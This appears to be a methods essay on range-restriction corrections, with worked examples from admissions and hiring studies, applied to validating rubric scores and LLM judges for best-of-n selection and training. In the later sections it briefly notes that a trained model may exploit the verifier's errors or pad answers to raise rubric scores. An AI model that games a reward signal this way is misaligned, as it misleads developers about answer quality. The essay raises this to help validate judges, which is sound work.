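*Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?* (Johnson, Deary and Bouchard, 2017) reports another of the rare comparisons between corrected correlations and true ones. Researchers had studied 1,208 people as children in Scotland, and 171 of them took part in a follow-up at about age 77. Johnson and colleagues calculated correlations between childhood measurements for these 171, corrected them, and compared them with the correlations for all 1,208. Some corrected correlations were too high and the rest were too low. The paper attributes the errors to small departures from normal distributions, but chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.07 in a sample of 171.

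They also simulated mild selection in a dataset of 436 adults, and about two thirds of the correlations became stronger. This is weak evidence against range restriction as a general rule, since many of the correlations were close to zero and some scores varied more after selection. But it is a good reason to check that selection has reduced the spread of scores before correcting for range restriction.

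The straight-line assumption must fail somewhere for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is correct, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that researchers had not studied how Thorndike's formulas perform on such outcomes. Corrected correlations for single rubric items, which a verifier marks as met or unmet, therefore need extra caution.

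### Correcting for selection on several scores

Developers often add the rubric score to something else, such as a safety score, and apply the cutoff to the total. The correction is then

corrected r = (r + ab(u² − 1)) / √((1 + a²(u² − 1))(1 + b²(u² − 1)))

where r is again the correlation between the rubric score and the experts' grades in the selected set, a and b are the correlations of these two measures with the total in the same set, and u is the ratio of standard deviations for the total.

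In 2017, Zimmermann and colleagues tested several techniques to correct for compensatory selection, in which a strength in one quality makes up for a weakness in another. Huber and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no such technique. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores correlated with later success at 0.6 and whose school grades correlated with it at 0.2. The test scores and grades were unrelated. A simulated university admitted the applicants with the highest sum of the two, and the researchers tried to recover the 0.6 correlation using outcomes for the admitted students only. The table gives the average error over 1,000 repetitions.

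| Share admitted | Formula for a cutoff on one score | Formula for a cutoff on a total | Expectation–maximization | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 20% | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.03 |

The last two methods treat the rejected applicants' outcomes as missing data. *Expectation–maximization* fills in the missing outcomes with predictions from the test scores and grades, recalculates the correlations, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. *Multiple imputation* fills in the missing outcomes several times with some random variation and averages the results.

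An analyst can therefore correct for compensatory selection if every score that affected selection was recorded for the whole pool. Admissions committees, however, also read letters and personal statements, which they seldom turn into numbers. Another correction, known as Case IV, handles selection on an unrecorded variable, but *Revisiting Case IV* points out that it relies on the untestable assumption that this variable is unrelated to performance once test scores are accounted for. Letters that help predict success violate this assumption. Huber and colleagues are thus right about the committees they had in mind, but not about a developer whose software calculates a total and logs every part of it.

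Zimmermann and colleagues also applied the methods to a medical school in Hamburg, which had admitted 207 of 714 applicants on their grades and a science test. Among the admitted students, the test's correlation with later exam results was 0.39. The formula for one score raised it to 0.56, and the other three methods gave 0.59 or 0.60. All four methods extrapolate from the same 207 students, so their close agreement does not confirm the result. They cite a more convincing study of learner drivers, who took the practical driving test even if they had failed the theory test. Researchers could therefore hide the practical results of those who had failed, estimate the correlation, and compare the estimate with the true value. The estimate from expectation–maximization was close to the true value.

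When selection depends on several scores in an unknown combination, analysts can use a more general method that Pearson introduced and the statistician D. N. Lawley extended:

1. Among the selected items, use all the selection scores together to predict the outcome. This gives a slope for each score and the variance that the scores leave unexplained.
2. Calculate the variances and covariances of the selection scores in the whole pool.
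3. Apply the slopes from step 1 to the pool's scores. This gives the covariance of each score with the outcome and, after adding the unexplained variance, the total variance of the outcome.
4. Convert the covariances to correlations.

*Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* (Jaehn, Hissbach et al., 2025) applied this method to 2,113 German medical students, using scores for everyone who had taken the admission tests. Better school grades correlated with better test scores at 0.28 among all test-takers but only at 0.08 to 0.10 among the students, as compensatory selection would predict. Correction raised one test's correlation with early university grades from 0.18 to 0.23 and the other's from 0.35 to 0.36. These changes were small because scores varied almost as much among students as among all test-takers.

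### Grading some of the discarded answers

All these methods estimate grades that nobody has collected. A developer can instead ask experts to grade some of the discarded answers. A university has little choice but to estimate, because it cannot observe how rejected applicants would have done.

*Inverse-probability weighting* estimates the correlation in the full pool of answers without assuming that the criteria are linearly related. It weights each graded answer by 1 divided by its chance of being graded. Suppose a judge scores 16 answers to each prompt, and experts grade the two with the highest scores and three drawn at random from the other 14. The top two were certain to be graded, so each has a weight of 1. Each of the other three had a 3 in 14 chance, so it gets a weight of about 4.7 to represent the ungraded answers as well. The analyst uses these weights to calculate the averages,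 variances and covariance needed for the correlation.

Unequal weights reduce precision. A common way to measure the loss is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here that gives 16² / 67.3 = 3.8, so the five graded answers provide the developer with roughly as much information about the pool as 3.8 random ones would.

Weighting cannot correct for a strict cutoff, because answers below it had no chance of being graded and no weight on the graded answers can represent them. If those answers had a small but unknown chance of being graded, the analyst has to estimate it from recorded information, and a small error in a tiny probability produces a large error in the weight. The analyst doesn't need to estimate these chances if the developer set them when drawing the sample.

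### Overcorrection

Correcting for selection can distort a correlation more than the selection did. Danielson and Burzette (2020), in *GRE and Undergraduate GPA as Predictors of Veterinary Medical School Grade Point Average*, studied five graduating classes at an American veterinary college. The paper's uncorrected correlations imply that undergraduate grades and GRE verbal scores explained about 24% of the variation in the class of 2015's licensing exam scores. After correction, the figure was 92%. Grades and a verbal test from years earlier are unlikely to predict an exam that well.

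One cause is that Danielson and Burzette used published figures for 62,122 students at 26 institutions and more than a million GRE test-takers, rather than figures for the college's own applicants. Undergraduate grades varied about three times as much in this reference group as among the veterinary students. The corrected correlations therefore describe a college that takes students from the whole range of undergraduates, including many who would never apply. A developer would make the same mistake by taking u from all the models on a public leaderboard when its own pool is one model's answers.

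The other cause is that they corrected each correlation separately before combining them in a regression. Correcting the correlation for grades assumes that grades have their full spread but verbal scores are still restricted, and correcting the one for verbal scores assumes the reverse. The two corrected values therefore belong to different hypothetical populations and should not be combined. If we use the Pearson–Lawley method with the same reference figures, and assume that grades and verbal scores are unrelated in the pool, the two measures explain about 67% of the variation. With a more plausible applicant pool, whose grades vary 1.5 times as much as the students' and whose verbal scores vary 1.2 times as much, they explain about 37%.

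Research on hiring has had a similar problem on a much larger scale. A widely cited 1998 summary put the average correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance at 0.51 after correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in a 2022 reanalysis, which they describe in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Without disputing the formulas, they objected that earlier researchers had calculated the typical loss of spread in studies of job applicants and applied that figure to every study. About 80% of the studies used existing employees, who had almost never been hired on the test in question, so their scores had lost little spread.

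The difference can be large. If an employer hires the top 10% of applicants on the test itself, u is 2.43. If it hires the top 10% on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, u for the test is about 1.12. The Case 2 formula raises a correlation of 0.25 to 0.53 with the first value of u and to 0.28 with the second.

Sackett and colleagues recommend correcting a correlation only when there is a sound basis for estimating the loss of spread. Critics replied that existing employees' scores can be substantially restricted too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only for cases where the test correlates above 0.70 with whatever the employer used for hiring and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They consider that combination implausible as an average. Their rule guards against large overcorrections, but leaving a correlation uncorrected amounts to assuming that u is 1, which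 may also be wrong. A developer who is unsure of u can report the corrected correlation for several plausible values of u.

### Why the formulas do not work for a newly trained model

The correction formulas require the selected answers to come from the pool and to have the same relationship between score and quality as the rest of the pool. Training breaks both conditions, because the new model writes answers that the old one would rarely or never have written. The new model may also have learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

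Suppose that rubric scores correlate with quality at 0.5 before training and 0.1 afterwards, and that they vary as much as before. Then u is 1 and the formula returns 0.1, because there is no range restriction to correct. The correlation fell because the relationship itself weakened. If the scores instead vary half as much after training, u is 2 and the formula returns 0.20. This is the correlation for hypothetical answers with the new relationship and the old spread, not for answers from the original model (0.5) or the trained one (0.1).

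In theory, weighting could recover the original distribution. Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), up to a constant, so weighting the trained model's answers by exp(−reward/β) would reverse the change. But if rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, one answer with a reward of 0 would count as much as 22,000 answers with a reward of 1. Real training also departs from this ideal. Even if weighting worked, a developer about to release the trained model would still need to know how well the rubric works on that model's answers, and the only way to find out is to have people grade some of them.

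### A design for a validation study

The example with 16 answers per prompt can be the basis for a full study with 200 prompts. The judge scores all 3,200 answers. For each prompt, the experts grade the top two answers and three random others, for a total of 1,000.

The most direct way to estimate the correlation in the pool is to grade a random sample drawn before selection. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) similarly recommends that researchers ideally estimate the validity of military aptitude tests from a random sample of applicants. However, experts would spend most of their time on answers that no user will see, and a purely random sample of 1,000 would include only about 125 of the 400 answers that ranked in the top two.

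Grading all 400 top answers along with 600 random others solves that problem by covering the whole range of scores. It can also show whether the rubric stops tracking quality above a certain score, which a single correlation would hide. However, estimates for the pool become somewhat less precise, and the analysis is more complicated because it needs sampling weights. Without them, the correlation among the 1,000 graded answers describes neither the pool nor the selected set.

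*Selection records.* The developer should save the scores of every answer, including discarded ones, along with the weights, cutoffs, rules for ties and any choices staff made by hand. With these records, the developer can calculate how much selection should have changed each correlation. A much larger change suggests another cause.

*Comparing answers to the same prompt* prevents differences in prompt difficulty from being mistaken for an ability to recognize good answers. In the 2026 Arena benchmark, most of the judge's overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers. With 1,000 graded answers, five for each of 200 prompts provide 800 independent comparisons within prompts, while two for each of 500 prompts provide only 500. However, results from fewer prompts may not hold for other kinds of questions.

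Different people should grade accuracy, helpfulness and safety, so that one person's general impression of an answer doesn't affect all three scores. This takes 3,000 single-criterion gradings instead of 1,000 that each cover all three. A cheaper option is to use separate graders for 40 of the prompts and check whether the correlations are lower there. Regrading some answers would also show how much noise weakens the correlations. The 2026 study of repair advice only partly separated the grading, using separate prompts but a single judge.

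A rubric can be tested by having experts compare the top two answers to each prompt, without seeing the scores, and say which is better. This tests the rubric on the decision that best-of-n selection requires, so no correction is necessary. If the rubric agrees with the experts 60% of the time, 200 pairs give about an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss. If it agrees 55% of the time, the same chance requires nearly 800 pairs. In 2025, Zhang, Wang and their co-authors used this kind of test to compare rubrics on pairs of strong answers, but with GPT-4.1 in place of the experts.

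A rubric can be checked against overall judgments from experts who have not seen it, since they can notice faults that it leaves out. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel of language models mostly preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it. Goel and colleagues instead asked human experts which research plans they preferred. Human judgments are expensive, and experts often disagree for good reasons.

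Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the way researchers handle such disagreement can change which judge looks best. Researchers usually make each rater pick one option, then combine the ratings into a single correct label. This hides cases where a rater finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable, and people and language models may resolve that ambiguity differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge they selected with the usual method performed 34% worse than the one they selected by accounting for ambiguity, though this figure comes from one dataset and one kind of rating. To capture the ambiguity, several experts should rate at least some of the answers and mark every option they consider reasonable. The developer should also test the judge on its intended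 task, such as deciding which answers to block, because high average agreement does not guarantee good decisions.

*The developer can repeat the study after training.* The trained model answers the same 200 prompts, and the experts grade its answers mixed with some of the old ones, without knowing which model wrote each answer. This roughly doubles the cost. The developer should compare both the correlation and the slope of expert grade against rubric score between the two models. If the slope and the scatter around it are unchanged but the rubric scores vary less, range restriction explains the weaker correlation, and harder rubric items may help. If the slope has fallen, an extra rubric point now goes with a smaller rise in expert grade, and the developer should look for padding or exploited errors. The comparison has to use random or properly weighted samples, because a cutoff on a composite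 score can also flatten the slope.

None of the rubric and judge studies discussed here combined all these steps. Mahmoud and colleagues probably came closest, since they compared the same 500 prompts before and after training, with and without the rubric. However, they used language models as judges and did not report how the correlations between criteria changed.

Developers can't afford a full round of expert grading at every checkpoint, but between rounds they can use a second judge that plays no part in training as a cheaper check. In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, such a judge's score peaked while the training judge's score kept rising. It would make sense to repeat the expert grading when the scores diverge like this, although two judges that share the same errors could both miss the problem.
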